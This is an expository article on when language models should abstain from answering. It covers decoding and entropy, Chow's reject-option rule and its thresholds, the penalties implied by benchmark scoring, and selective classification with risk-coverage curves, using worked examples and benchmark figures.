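# Should a language model decide whether to answer before it starts writing?

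## Abstention and the points at which a model can decide

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which piece of text is likely to come next, writes it, and repeats this until the reply is complete. This procedure does not guarantee that the reply is true, and a model that lacks a fact will often make up a plausible one. The model can instead abstain, which means declining to give a substantive answer because the answer would probably be wrong or because the question has no definite answer. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines the term more broadly, as any partial or full refusal to answer a query. Under this definition, "I don't know" is full abstention, while a reply that disclaims an answer and then offers a guess is partial abstention.

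A model can abstain before it writes anything, partway through, or once it has a complete answer to inspect. The best choice depends largely on how well one can predict, at each point, whether the answer will be right.

### How a model writes a reply

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly longer version of the question "What is the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton?" to illustrate how it grades replies. Coke is the fuel left after baking coal, and its heating value is the heat a given weight releases when it burns. The right answer is 24.8.

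Software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numbers or punctuation marks. At each token the model computes a hidden state, a vector of numbers that also draws on all the tokens before it. From the hidden state at the last position it computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities, the next-token distribution:

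$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. Suppose that for the coke question the model gives 40% to "24", 25% to "28", 20% to "25" and 15% to "I", the opening of a reply such as "I'm not certain". Entropy measures how spread out such a distribution is: $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, here about 1.9 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options. With 97% on "24" and 1% on each of the others it would be about 0.24 bits. Low entropy means that the next token is nearly settled, which is compatible with its being wrong.

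The model still has to pick a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, so this model would always start with "24". Sampling draws at random from the distribution, so about 15 replies in 100 would start with "I" and probably turn into abstentions. Whether the same model in the same state abstains sometimes or never therefore depends on the temperature, a setting unrelated to the information stored in the model. The temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. Values near zero amount to greedy decoding, and higher values flatten the distribution. Artificial Analysis, the benchmarking firm that employs Jackson and colleagues, uses 0 for models that reply directly and 0.6 for reasoning models, unless a model's maker recommends otherwise, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

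After choosing a token, the model adds it to the text and computes the distribution for the next token from the longer text. A reasoning model writes a reasoning trace before its reply. The trace can run to thousands of tokens, and users often do not see it.

### Reasons to decline

Wen and colleagues sort the grounds for abstention by where the trouble lies: in the query, in the model's knowledge, or in a conflict with human values. For a prompt $x$ and a candidate response $y$, their idealized system abstains if

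$$a(x) < \theta_a \quad\text{or}\quad c(x,y) < \theta_c \quad\text{or}\quad h(x,y) < \theta_h$$

Here $a$ is a score for whether the question has an answer, $c$ is the model's confidence in its response, and $h$ is a score for how well the exchange fits human values. The designer sets each threshold $\theta$.

The coke question has an answer, but a model may not know it. A model may also solve a problem on some attempts and fail on others, so researchers have to choose how many successes count as ability. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) sampled five attempts at each problem. They required one success for open-ended mathematics and three for multiple-choice science, where a guess is more likely to be right.

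If the coke question left out "per short ton", the problem would then be in the prompt. Several figures would be right, depending on which unit of weight the user meant, and more knowledge wouldn't help a model choose among them. Wen and colleagues class ambiguous and incomplete questions as problems with the prompt, along with questions that nobody could answer and questions with insufficient or conflicting context.

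Declining a request for help in poisoning someone is a safety refusal, since the model may know the answer. The subject here is abstention for two other reasons: the model lacks the knowledge, or the question has no determinate answer. Safety refusals are relevant only where the mechanism inside the model that produces them also produces these other kinds of abstention.

Researchers also disagree about which replies count as abstentions. Under the grading prompt in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026), a reply counts if it expresses high uncertainty, states assumptions or points out a fault in the question. Jackson and colleagues record a question as not attempted only when the reply contains no answer. A wrong answer such as "I'm really not sure, perhaps 28" would probably be an abstention under the first rule and an error under the second, so abstention rates from different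 papers are rarely comparable.

### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, the benchmark of Jackson and colleagues, tests how well models recall specialist facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering without documents or search tools. The models are told that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply. For the coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted. Because the question-writing process rewrites or discards ambiguous questions, the benchmark is almost entirely about missing knowledge.

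The firm's headline figure for guessing is the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partially correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes correct answers. A rate of 50% means the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it failed to get right, which may be a small part of the test.

In October 2026 the firm moved to version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000 and omits those that had become too easy. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported a rate of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum reasoning effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 4% for the earlier Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model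 in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

The benchmark's net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it can be used to work out how many wrong answers a user would see. The table combines the October figures with those for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from Artificial Analysis' current results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. A "≈" marks a value computed from the published ones.

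| Model (reasoning effort) | Correct | Net score | Wrong, as share of all questions | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 67 | ≈12% | ≈57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | ≈65% | 48 | ≈17% | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 54 | ≈5% | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | ≈48% | 46 | ≈2% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy and the best net score on the leaderboard, but on more than half of the questions it doesn't get right, it guesses wrongly instead of abstaining. Whether that is acceptable depends on how heavily wrong answers should be penalized. In the net score, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. If it cancelled three, Gemini 4 Carbon would score about the same as Fable 5.2, and with any larger penalty it would lead. A model can also have a low rate of wrong guesses without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a far smaller model, has one of the lowest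 rates on the leaderboard, at 8%.

Gemini 4 Carbon's guessing rate was 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort, so longer thinking went with more guessing in this model. This is only one comparison, and because the benchmark grades only finished replies, it doesn't show when in the writing the model settled on a guess.

### Before, during and after writing

In input-only abstention, the model uses only the prompt to decide whether to answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) measures the model's preference at this point. It sorts opening tokens into those that begin answers and those that begin abstentions, then compares the highest logit in each set. The paper measures this early on the grounds that once a model has started writing, its preference depends partly on what it happened to write. Yang and colleagues also have the model decide before it attempts a problem, choosing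 between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. They report that models without special training tend to overestimate themselves.

In dynamic abstention, a check runs while the model writes and stops the model once the chance that its final answer will be correct falls below a threshold. This category includes stopping rules for reasoning traces.

Post-hoc selection happens after the model has written its whole answer. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), for example, the model sees a multiple-choice question again with its own previous answer and must reply with a single letter, A to output the answer or B to abstain.

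In the formula of Wen and colleagues, the confidence term $c(x,y)$ depends on both the input and a response. Input-only abstention requires a $c(x)$ that works nearly as well without the response, and much of the dispute is about whether one exists. Their survey groups methods by whether they process the input, the model's internals or the output, but this grouping doesn't show which methods need a response. It lists 2022 work by Kadavath and colleagues under internals, although Yang and colleagues note that one of the predictors in that work estimates whether the model knows an answer before it has generated one.

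"Before answering" is also ambiguous because it can mean before the first decoding step, when the model has read the prompt and picks its first output token, or before the first answer token, which is the first to carry part of the answer. The two coincide if the reply to the coke question is just "24.8". If the reply is "The higher heating value of coal coke is 24.8", the model writes several words before the number, and the opening "The" shows that it is inclined to answer but not which figure it will give. The answering set in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* includes both openings that can be answers in themselves, such as "Yes" and "No", and openings that only lead up to an answer, such as "According to" and "The answer is".

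A model's verdict can come long after its response begins, and experimenters sometimes arrange this on purpose. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) asks a small model whether the sum of four numbers is even and requires a five-line response with the verdict on the last line. With a reasoning trace, the gap may be thousands of tokens. In one setting studied by Yang and colleagues, the model writes about 151 tokens of rationale and decision before it attempts the problem, so the decision comes well after the first decoding step. They also tried putting the decision before the analysis and found similar performance in the three settings they compared.

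### What a commitment at the first step would be

The question is whether a system should choose between answering and abstaining after the model reads the prompt but before it writes a token, and whether that choice should be binding.

A binding choice to abstain uses the least compute, since the model writes one sentence and stops. However, it leads to false abstention, in which the model declines some questions it would have answered correctly. An operator can detect these cases only by running the model on the declined questions anyway. A binding choice to answer prevents the system from abstaining later, even if the trace goes wrong halfway.

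A provisional choice to answer is easier to revise than a provisional choice to abstain. Answering produces new evidence, such as intermediate results that fail to agree. A model that abstains writes "I'm not certain of the exact value", which doesn't help establish whether it would have produced 24.8. In practice, an early decision to abstain therefore tends to be final, but a model that starts answering can still withdraw the answer before the user sees it. An interface that shows each token as it appears shortens this period, because a wrong figure is already on the screen when the model withdraws it.

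Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the whole reply, so a model stopped halfway and continued greedily must end in the same answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* points out that this agreement follows from determinism and is not evidence of early commitment. The paper instead measures how much probability the model gives to each possible final answer from each earlier state. In the coke example, greedy decoding always opens with "24", yet the model put 60% of its probability elsewhere.

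### What it means for the signal to degrade

One argument for deciding early is that the signal for abstaining gets worse as the model writes. This claim can mean several things, which need different remedies.

Information about whether the answer will be correct may actually disappear from the hidden states as the model writes. The hidden state after the question might reflect that the model has no firm memory of coke's heating value, while the states twenty tokens later represent only what is needed to finish the sentence. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, would then do worse at the later position however well it was trained. This interpretation most directly supports deciding early, although a system could still store the early estimate and use it later.

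Or a particular readout may stop showing information that is still there. Entropy is prone to this. Once the model has written "24", the next token is almost certainly a decimal point, so entropy drops close to zero even though the model has no more information about coke than before. In that case, a better readout is needed, but the timing of the decision doesn't have to change.

A model may also stop acting on the signal even when anyone can still read it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) separates the process into two stages. The model first generates an answer and a confidence signal, then compares that confidence with a threshold to decide whether to answer or abstain. The decision rule also includes a parameter called the policy temperature. A model with excellent confidence estimates will still guess at nearly everything if its threshold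 is very low. The clearest symptom is that the model notes in its reasoning that the question lacks a necessary figure, then assumes one and answers anyway. The detection-to-abstention gap is the share of cases in which this happens. Moving the decision to the first step would not close the gap, because the model may not yet have noticed what is missing.

The hallucination rates in the table cannot distinguish between these cases. A model with a 50% rate may be unable to tell its good answers from its bad ones, or it may tell them apart well but have a threshold for answering that suits an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

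## Chow's rule for when to refuse

How sure a model should be before it answers depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. C. K. Chow, an engineer at the office-machine maker Burroughs, worked out this relation in the 1950s for machines that read printed characters. Researchers now apply his rule to language models, often as a scoring scheme.

### The reject option in character recognition

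Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) describes a machine for reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on bank checks and other business documents. A read head turns each character into an electrical signal, and the machine compares samples of that signal with those expected from each possible character. The machine would make no mistakes if the printing were perfect and the electronics noiseless, but worn print and electrical noise can leave a signal that fits two characters about equally well.

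Chow therefore let the machine reject a character, so that a person could inspect it or the machine could scan it again. In his design for the case where all errors are equally bad, each possible character has a channel whose output is proportional to that character's probability. Rejection has its own channel, whose output is a fixed fraction of the sum of the others. The machine chooses the option with the largest output, so it rejects exactly when the probability of the most likely character is less than that fraction of the total probability.

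### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs $d$, a number between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability, given all the evidence at hand, that the best available answer is correct. Answering then costs $1-p$ on average and abstaining costs $d$, so the machine should answer if

$$1-p \le d, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p \ge 1-d.$$

No policy has a lower total loss than choosing whichever of answering or refusing has the lower loss on each question. This is because the total is a sum over questions, and a decision about one question doesn't change the loss on another. Choosing at random between the two options doesn't help either, because the average of two losses is never below the smaller one.

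Only the differences between costs matter. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which he wrote after moving to IBM, gives the general form. If a correct answer costs $W_c$, a rejection $W_r$ and an error $W_e$, the highest chance of error worth tolerating is

$$t = \frac{W_r - W_c}{W_e - W_c}$$

and the machine should answer if $p \ge 1-t$.

If the penalty is 10 for an error, 2 for an abstention and zero for a correct answer, then $t = 0.2$ and the threshold for answering is 0.8. At $p = 0.9$, answering carries an average penalty of 1, which is less than the 2 for abstaining. At $p = 0.75$ the average penalty is 2.5, so the model should abstain. If the model's best figure in the coke question had a 40% chance of being right, the average penalty for answering would be 6, and answering would make sense only if the penalty for abstaining were at least that large.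 Giving a correct answer a reward of 5 instead of zero lowers the threshold to about 0.53, because a model that abstains then also gives up the chance of that reward.

The number of possible answers also affects when a machine abstains. On a yes-or-no question, the more probable answer always has a probability of at least 1/2, so a machine set to accept a 50% chance of error never abstains. With four options, it never abstains if set to accept a 75% chance. An open question such as the one about coke has so many possible answers that this limit has almost no effect.

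### What one more abstention buys

Raising the threshold removes errors, but it removes correct answers as well. Chow's 1970 paper gives the exchange rate. Let $R(t)$ be the share of questions the machine rejects when it tolerates a chance of error up to $t$, and let $E(t)$ be the share of all questions that it answers wrongly. Then

$$E(t) = -\int_0^t s\,dR(s), \qquad \frac{dE}{dR} = -t.$$

The integral adds up the increases in the error rate as the tolerance rises from zero, where the machine answers only if it is certain and makes no errors. When the tolerance rises from $s$ to $s + ds$, the machine begins to answer questions on which its best answer has a chance of error of about $s$. These questions make up a share $-dR(s)$ of the total, with a minus sign because $R$ is falling. A fraction $s$ of the new answers are wrong, so the error rate grows by $-s\,dR(s)$.

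For example, if the probability of the more likely answer is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across a set of yes-or-no questions, then $R(t) = 1 - 2t$ and $E(t) = t^2$. The table uses the earlier penalties of 10 for an error and 2 for an abstention.

| Answer if $p$ is at least | Abstentions | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of answers | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
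| 50% (always answer) | 0% | 25% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 40% | 9% | 15% | 1.7 |
| 80% | 60% | 4% | 10% | 1.6 |
| 90% | 80% | 1% | 5% | 1.7 |
| Never answer | 100% | 0% | – | 2.0 |

The penalty is lowest at a threshold of 80%, as the rule predicts. If the threshold were raised to 90%, the model would decline 20 more questions out of every 100, and it would have answered 17 of those correctly and 3 incorrectly.

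Someone choosing a threshold can use the slope to see how many more abstentions it takes to prevent one more error. At a threshold of 80%, five more abstentions prevent about one error, and the other four are false abstentions. At 95%, preventing one error takes 20 abstentions. Each abstention therefore prevents fewer errors as the threshold rises, and removing the last few errors takes a great many abstentions.

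The threshold also differs from the error rate that users see. In the table, a threshold of 80% leaves 10% of the answers wrong rather than 20%, because most of the answered questions lie well above the threshold. The share of answers that are wrong is called the selective risk, and it can't exceed $t$ if the probabilities are right.

Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived a similar limit on abstentions for problems with two classes. Each rejected question would have had a chance of error above $t$ if answered, so the share of rejections can't exceed the error rate of a system that answers everything, divided by $t$. If a model that always answers is wrong 5% of the time, a confidence threshold of 80% ($t = 0.2$) will make it abstain on at most 25% of questions.

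Chow also pointed out that the integral can be used to calculate the error rate from the rejection rates at a range of thresholds, without checking any answers. This is useful because a machine can easily count its own rejections, while finding errors requires someone to check the answers. The operator of a language model could do this with ordinary user questions, provided that the model's probabilities are accurate. To test whether they are, the operator can check a sample of answers by hand and compare the error rate with the calculated one. Chow recommended much the same comparison for testing the assumptions behind a recognition system.

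### Three ways to state the goal

Often nobody can say what an abstention costs. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that errors and rejections may come in different units. In medicine, for instance, an error may harm a patient, while an abstention takes up a doctor's time. They compare three ways to state what the system should achieve:

- With a fixed cost, the system minimizes the expected cost, given a price for each rejection.
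- With a maximum risk, it answers as many questions as it can while keeping the selective risk below a limit.
- With a minimum coverage, it makes the selective risk as low as possible while answering at least a given share of questions. Solving this problem for every level of coverage traces out the risk–coverage curve.

Setting a minimum coverage is the same as capping the rejection rate. According to Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, Chow had already solved the problem with such a cap in 1957, under a continuity assumption. They recommend a cap when the main constraint is the capacity to process the inputs the machine rejects, such as the number of human reviewers.

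Franc and colleagues proved that all three goals lead to the same kind of strategy. For each question $x$, the system picks the answer with the lowest expected loss, $r(x)$. It then gives this answer with probability

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x) < \alpha \\ \nu & \text{if } r(x) = \alpha \\ 0 & \text{if } r(x) > \alpha \end{cases}$$

If every error has a loss of 1, then $r(x) = 1-p$ and this is Chow's rule. The goals differ only in the values of the threshold $\alpha$ and the probability $\nu$. The proof also shows that if the answering part is fixed and its answers are not the best possible, a threshold on its expected loss is still the best way to decide which of them to use.

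The coin toss with probability $\nu$ matters when many questions have exactly the same expected loss. In one of Chow's examples, 3/8 of the inputs fit two classes, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, and the rest are certain. A fixed threshold can either reject all the ambiguous inputs and make no errors, or reject none and get 1/8 of all inputs wrong. To reject 20% of inputs, the machine has to choose at random among the ambiguous ones. A language model that expresses its confidence only in round numbers would have the same problem.

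In the yes-or-no example, a threshold of 80% is optimal whether the operator sets costs of 10 and 2, caps selective risk at 10% or requires coverage of at least 40%. Suppose users then stop asking the questions on which the model is more than 90% sure. With fixed costs, the threshold stays at 80% and the model answers a quarter of the remaining questions. Under the 10% risk limit, it has to refuse almost every question. To keep its coverage at 40%, it has to lower the threshold to 74%, which raises the selective risk to 18%. An operator can set the threshold without knowing which questions will arrive only if the costs are fixed. Shekhar and colleagues note that with a capped rejection rate, the threshold has to be estimated from data.

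### When the probabilities are only estimates

Chow's proof requires the true probability that an answer is correct, but real systems have only estimates. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that when the estimates contain errors, Chow's single threshold no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections. They proposed separate thresholds for the classes and reported that these worked better on remote-sensing images.

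Moving the threshold can correct estimation errors that don't change how a model ranks questions. Suppose a model reports 95% confidence when its true chance of being correct is 80%, and its reported confidence always rises with the true chance. Raising the threshold on reported confidence from 80% to 95% then restores the optimal policy. Franc and colleagues show that an optimal strategy can be constructed from any score that ranks questions by expected loss. A single threshold fails when estimation errors differ between kinds of questions and so change the ranking.

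For example, a model might report 85% confidence on 100 history questions and 100 chemistry questions, but get 95% of the history right and only 60% of the chemistry. If the penalty is 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for abstaining, answering all 200 questions gives a total penalty of 450, and abstaining on all of them gives 400. A single confidence threshold can't separate the two subjects because the model reports the same confidence for both. With a threshold below 85% for history and above 85% for chemistry, the model would answer only the history questions, for a total penalty of 250.

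Separate thresholds are harder to set for a language model than for a character reader, which has a short, fixed list of classes. Answers to open questions have no such list, so an operator would have to group the questions some other way, perhaps by subject, and collect enough checked answers in each group to set its threshold.

A more basic difference is that Chow's machine computes a probability for every possible character before it chooses between answering and rejecting, while a language model that has only read the prompt may not have worked out its answer yet. Its $p$ therefore has to be a forecast of how likely its eventual answer is to be correct. The rule still works if the forecast is accurate. But Chow's proof compares only answering and rejecting on the present evidence, and a language model can also write more and decide later.

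### Thresholds implied by scoring schemes

Any way of scoring a test assigns values to errors and abstentions, intentionally or not. If a correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, answering earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ points on average, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is correct. This is positive when $p$ is above 1/2, so the implied threshold is 1/2. The net score of AA-Omniscience uses these values, which can also serve as a reward in training.

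With a penalty of $L$ points for an error, answering pays if

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

To make a confidence of $t$ the break-even point, the test designer therefore sets the penalty to $L = t/(1-t)$. Here $t$ is the confidence required to answer, which is 1 minus the $t$ in Chow's equations. Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, and the example with costs of 10 and 2 corresponds to a penalty of 4. Gemini 4 Carbon scores the same as Claude Fable 5.2 on AA-Omniscience at a penalty of 3, which is equivalent to requiring 75% confidence.

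A model's overall score doesn't show whether it uses the right threshold. Of the Fable 5.2 answers that were clearly right or clearly wrong, about 13% were wrong, far below the 50% chance of error at which answering stops raising the net score. But the rule concerns a model's least certain answers. If Fable 5.2 were right on only 30% of those, it would gain points by abstaining on them.

Plain accuracy gives no penalty for errors, so its implied threshold is zero and even a wild guess is worth making. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why models go on guessing despite training meant to prevent it, since developers select and tune models for high benchmark scores. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and the matching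 penalty of $t/(1-t)$. Some exams for people, such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have also penalized wrong answers. (The paper lists the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

Giving $t$ points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error creates the same incentive. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used this scoring rule to test Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 short factual questions. They wanted to know which scoring schemes would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which the model writes two independent answers and abstains if they disagree. This safeguard is a form of post-hoc selection.

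Under plain accuracy, the safeguard lowered every model's score, with GPT-5 falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the questions stated a rubric equivalent to a one-point penalty for each error, the safeguard raised every score, and GPT-5 went from 0.18 to 0.30. Stating the rubric also helped without the safeguard, raising GPT-5's score under the same penalty from 0.05 to 0.18.

The models did much worse at higher penalties. Kalai and colleagues found that all four scored below zero without the safeguard under rubrics equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. A negative score means that more than 25% of a model's answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than 10% at a penalty of 9. Chow's rule with accurate probabilities would on average keep the selective risk below these limits, so either the models' probability estimates were too high or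 the models did not apply the threshold they were given.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that in ordinary use there is usually no stated threshold, so a model has to judge the stakes itself. They note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but that ranking is compatible with any threshold between 0 and 1.

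## Selective classification and the risk–coverage curve

Chow's rule needs the probability that an answer is right. A language model usually supplies only a score that tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so an operator has to use checked answers to measure how many wrong ones score above each threshold. Selective classification is the study of classifiers that may decline to answer, and most of its results concern the trade-off between risk, the error rate among the questions answered, and coverage, the share of questions answered.

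El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define a selective classifier as a pair $(f, g)$. The function $f$ gives an answer to the question $x$, and $g(x)$ is 1 if the system uses that answer and 0 if it abstains. Values in between stand for a coin toss. Coverage and selective risk are then

$$\Phi(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]}$$

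where $y$ is the right answer and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Coverage is simply the share of questions answered.

In this notation, $g$ depends only on the question. An image classifier computes its answer in a single pass, so $g$ can still take the answer into account, whereas for a language model $g$ can do this only after the model has written an answer.

### Answering without any errors

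El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a classifier could avoid all errors and still answer a useful share of questions. They assumed the labels contain no noise and the true rule belongs to a known set of candidate rules. Their strategy keeps every candidate that fits all the training examples and answers only where they all agree.

Suppose a classifier must say whether a whole number from 1 to 100 reaches an unknown cutoff, and the training examples show that 30 falls short and 60 does not. The cutoff could be anything from 31 to 60. The classifier can safely answer for numbers up to 30 and from 60 upward, but it has to abstain on the 29 numbers in between.

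El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that no strategy that is certain to avoid errors has higher coverage than this one. If the set of candidates is finite, the share of questions that the strategy declines shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. This guarantee does not hold in general for infinite sets. They constructed a case with linear classifiers (which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions) where any strategy that never errs has to decline every question.

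Neither assumption holds for language models. Their training text contains mistakes, and nobody can specify a set of candidate rules that is sure to include the one that answers every question correctly. A language model that answers anything useful will therefore make some errors, and the operator has to choose how many to accept.

### A curve for ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten questions, and its answers are sorted by confidence score, highest first. With R for right and W for wrong, the order is R R R W R R W R W W. Gradually lowering the score threshold accepts one more answer at a time.

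| Coverage | Answer added | Selective risk | Selective risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | R | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | R | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | R | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | W | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | R | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | R | 17% | 0% |
| 70% | W | 29% | 14% |
| 80% | R | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | W | 33% | 33% |
| 100% | W | 40% | 40% |
| Average | | 19% | 11% |

The first and third columns give the risk–coverage curve. The area under the curve is its average height, 0.19, and lower is better. A perfect ranking would put the six right answers ahead of the four wrong ones and reduce the area to 0.11. The area can't reach zero because the model gets four questions wrong when it answers all ten, whatever their order. A random order would have an expected risk of 40% at every coverage level, and so an expected area of 0.40.

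AUROC summarizes the same ranking by comparing each right answer with each wrong one. The right answer has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

### Ranking and calibration

The risk–coverage curve depends only on the order of the scores. If the model reported 99% confidence in its six right answers and 98% in its four wrong ones, its ranking would be perfect, even though its stated confidence would be far above its 60% accuracy. If it reported 60% for all ten, it would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence would match how often it was right. But no threshold could separate the right answers from the wrong ones, so the scores would be useless for choosing which questions to decline.

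Correcting the probabilities may not change the risk–coverage curve, because a correction that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the set of accepted answers at each coverage level (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*). Temperature scaling, the most common correction, adjusts the softmax temperature to fit a set of checked answers. It can change the order of the scores slightly when there are more than two options, because the top option's probability depends on all the logits. When Rabanser and Papernot tried it on Google's Gemma 3 4B, it reduced the calibration error but did not improve the ranking. Averaging five separately fine-tuned copies of the model improved both.

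An operator who must answer a fixed share of questions needs only a good ranking of them, but one with a fixed penalty for errors also needs to know at what score errors become too likely.

### Comparing systems at matched coverage

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another answers 80% with 90% accuracy. On 1,000 questions, the first gives about 50 answers, with an average of 0.5 errors, while the second gives about 720 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The second model's selective risk is ten times as high, but it gives more than 14 times as many right answers. If each error cancels out one right answer, the second model scores far higher. The first scores higher only if each error cancels out more than about 8.4 right answers, which corresponds to requiring 89% confidence before answering.

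This calculation compares the models' thresholds as much as the models themselves. The bolder model might be more accurate than the cautious one if it gave only its 50 most confident answers. Its overall accuracy doesn't settle this, because its 80 errors could include all of those answers or none of them. Matching coverage means raising the bolder model's threshold until it also answers 5% of the questions, then comparing error rates. If the cautious model assigns scores to the answers it withholds, the two can also be compared at 80% coverage. A model that simply writes "I don't know" provides only one point on its risk–coverage curve, so the other system has to be adjusted to match that coverage.

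Two confidence scores can produce very different error rates at the same coverage, even for the same classifier. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared two scores on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. At 60% coverage, the classifier's error rate was 10% when the score was its highest softmax probability, and more than 20% when the score was how much its output varied as the experimenters randomly switched off parts of the network.

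The area under the curve summarizes performance at every coverage level, but it depends on both the model's accuracy and the quality of its ranking. A normalized version subtracts the area for a perfect ranking, then divides the result by the overall error rate minus the area for a perfect ranking. It is 0 for a perfect ranking, about 1 for a random one, and 0.26 in the ten-question example.

The two measures can disagree. Heng and Soh (2025) tested an image classifier in *Know When to Abstain*. The area rose from 0.048 on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 0.126 when the test set also included corrupted ones, while the normalized area fell slightly, from 0.246 to 0.226. The classifier made many more mistakes on the harder set but was about as good at ranking them below its correct answers. Both areas give equal weight to every coverage level, including levels at which nobody would run the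 system.

### The best possible selection score

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses, identifies the score with the lowest possible curve. Heng and Soh apply it to the hypotheses that an answer is right and that it is wrong. The best score is the likelihood ratio

$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the probability of seeing the evidence $x$ when the model is right, and $p_w(x)$ is the probability of seeing it when the model is wrong. Among all rules that discard the same share of right answers, a threshold on this ratio lets through the fewest wrong ones. Any score that puts the questions in the same order is equally good.

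For example, take a model that answers 60% of questions correctly, and let the evidence be whether two sampled answers agree. Suppose they agree on 80% of the questions that the model gets right and on 20% of those it gets wrong, so agreement has a likelihood ratio of 4. Bayes' rule turns this into odds of being right:

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid x)}{P(\text{wrong} \mid x)} = s(x) \cdot \frac{a}{1-a}$$

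where $a$ is the model's overall accuracy. Agreement gives odds of $4 \times 1.5 = 6$, or an 86% chance of being right, and disagreement gives 27%. Under Chow's rule with a threshold of 80%, the model answers if the samples agree. If it then faces harder questions, on which it is right only 30% of the time, agreement means a 63% chance of being right. The ratio still ranks the questions in the best order, but the model should now abstain on all of them.

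Nobody knows the true ratio, so practical scores approximate it. Heng and Soh prove that the highest softmax probability is optimal if it equals the real chance of being right. They also built scores that measure whether a new input's internal representation in the network is closer to those of examples the classifier got right or to those of examples it got wrong. For the image classifier, this reduced the average area from 0.113 to 0.065 compared with a standard distance score that ignores whether the classifier was right. For a text classifier on Amazon reviews that included unfamiliar ones, the same change reduced the area from 0.222 to 0.144. But the highest softmax probability alone did slightly better there, at 0.139, and the best combination of scores reached 0.136.

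Heng and Soh leave text generation to future work. The lemma applies to whatever evidence the score uses. For a language model, that evidence could be the prompt alone or the prompt and a finished answer.

### Sources of the gap to a perfect ranking

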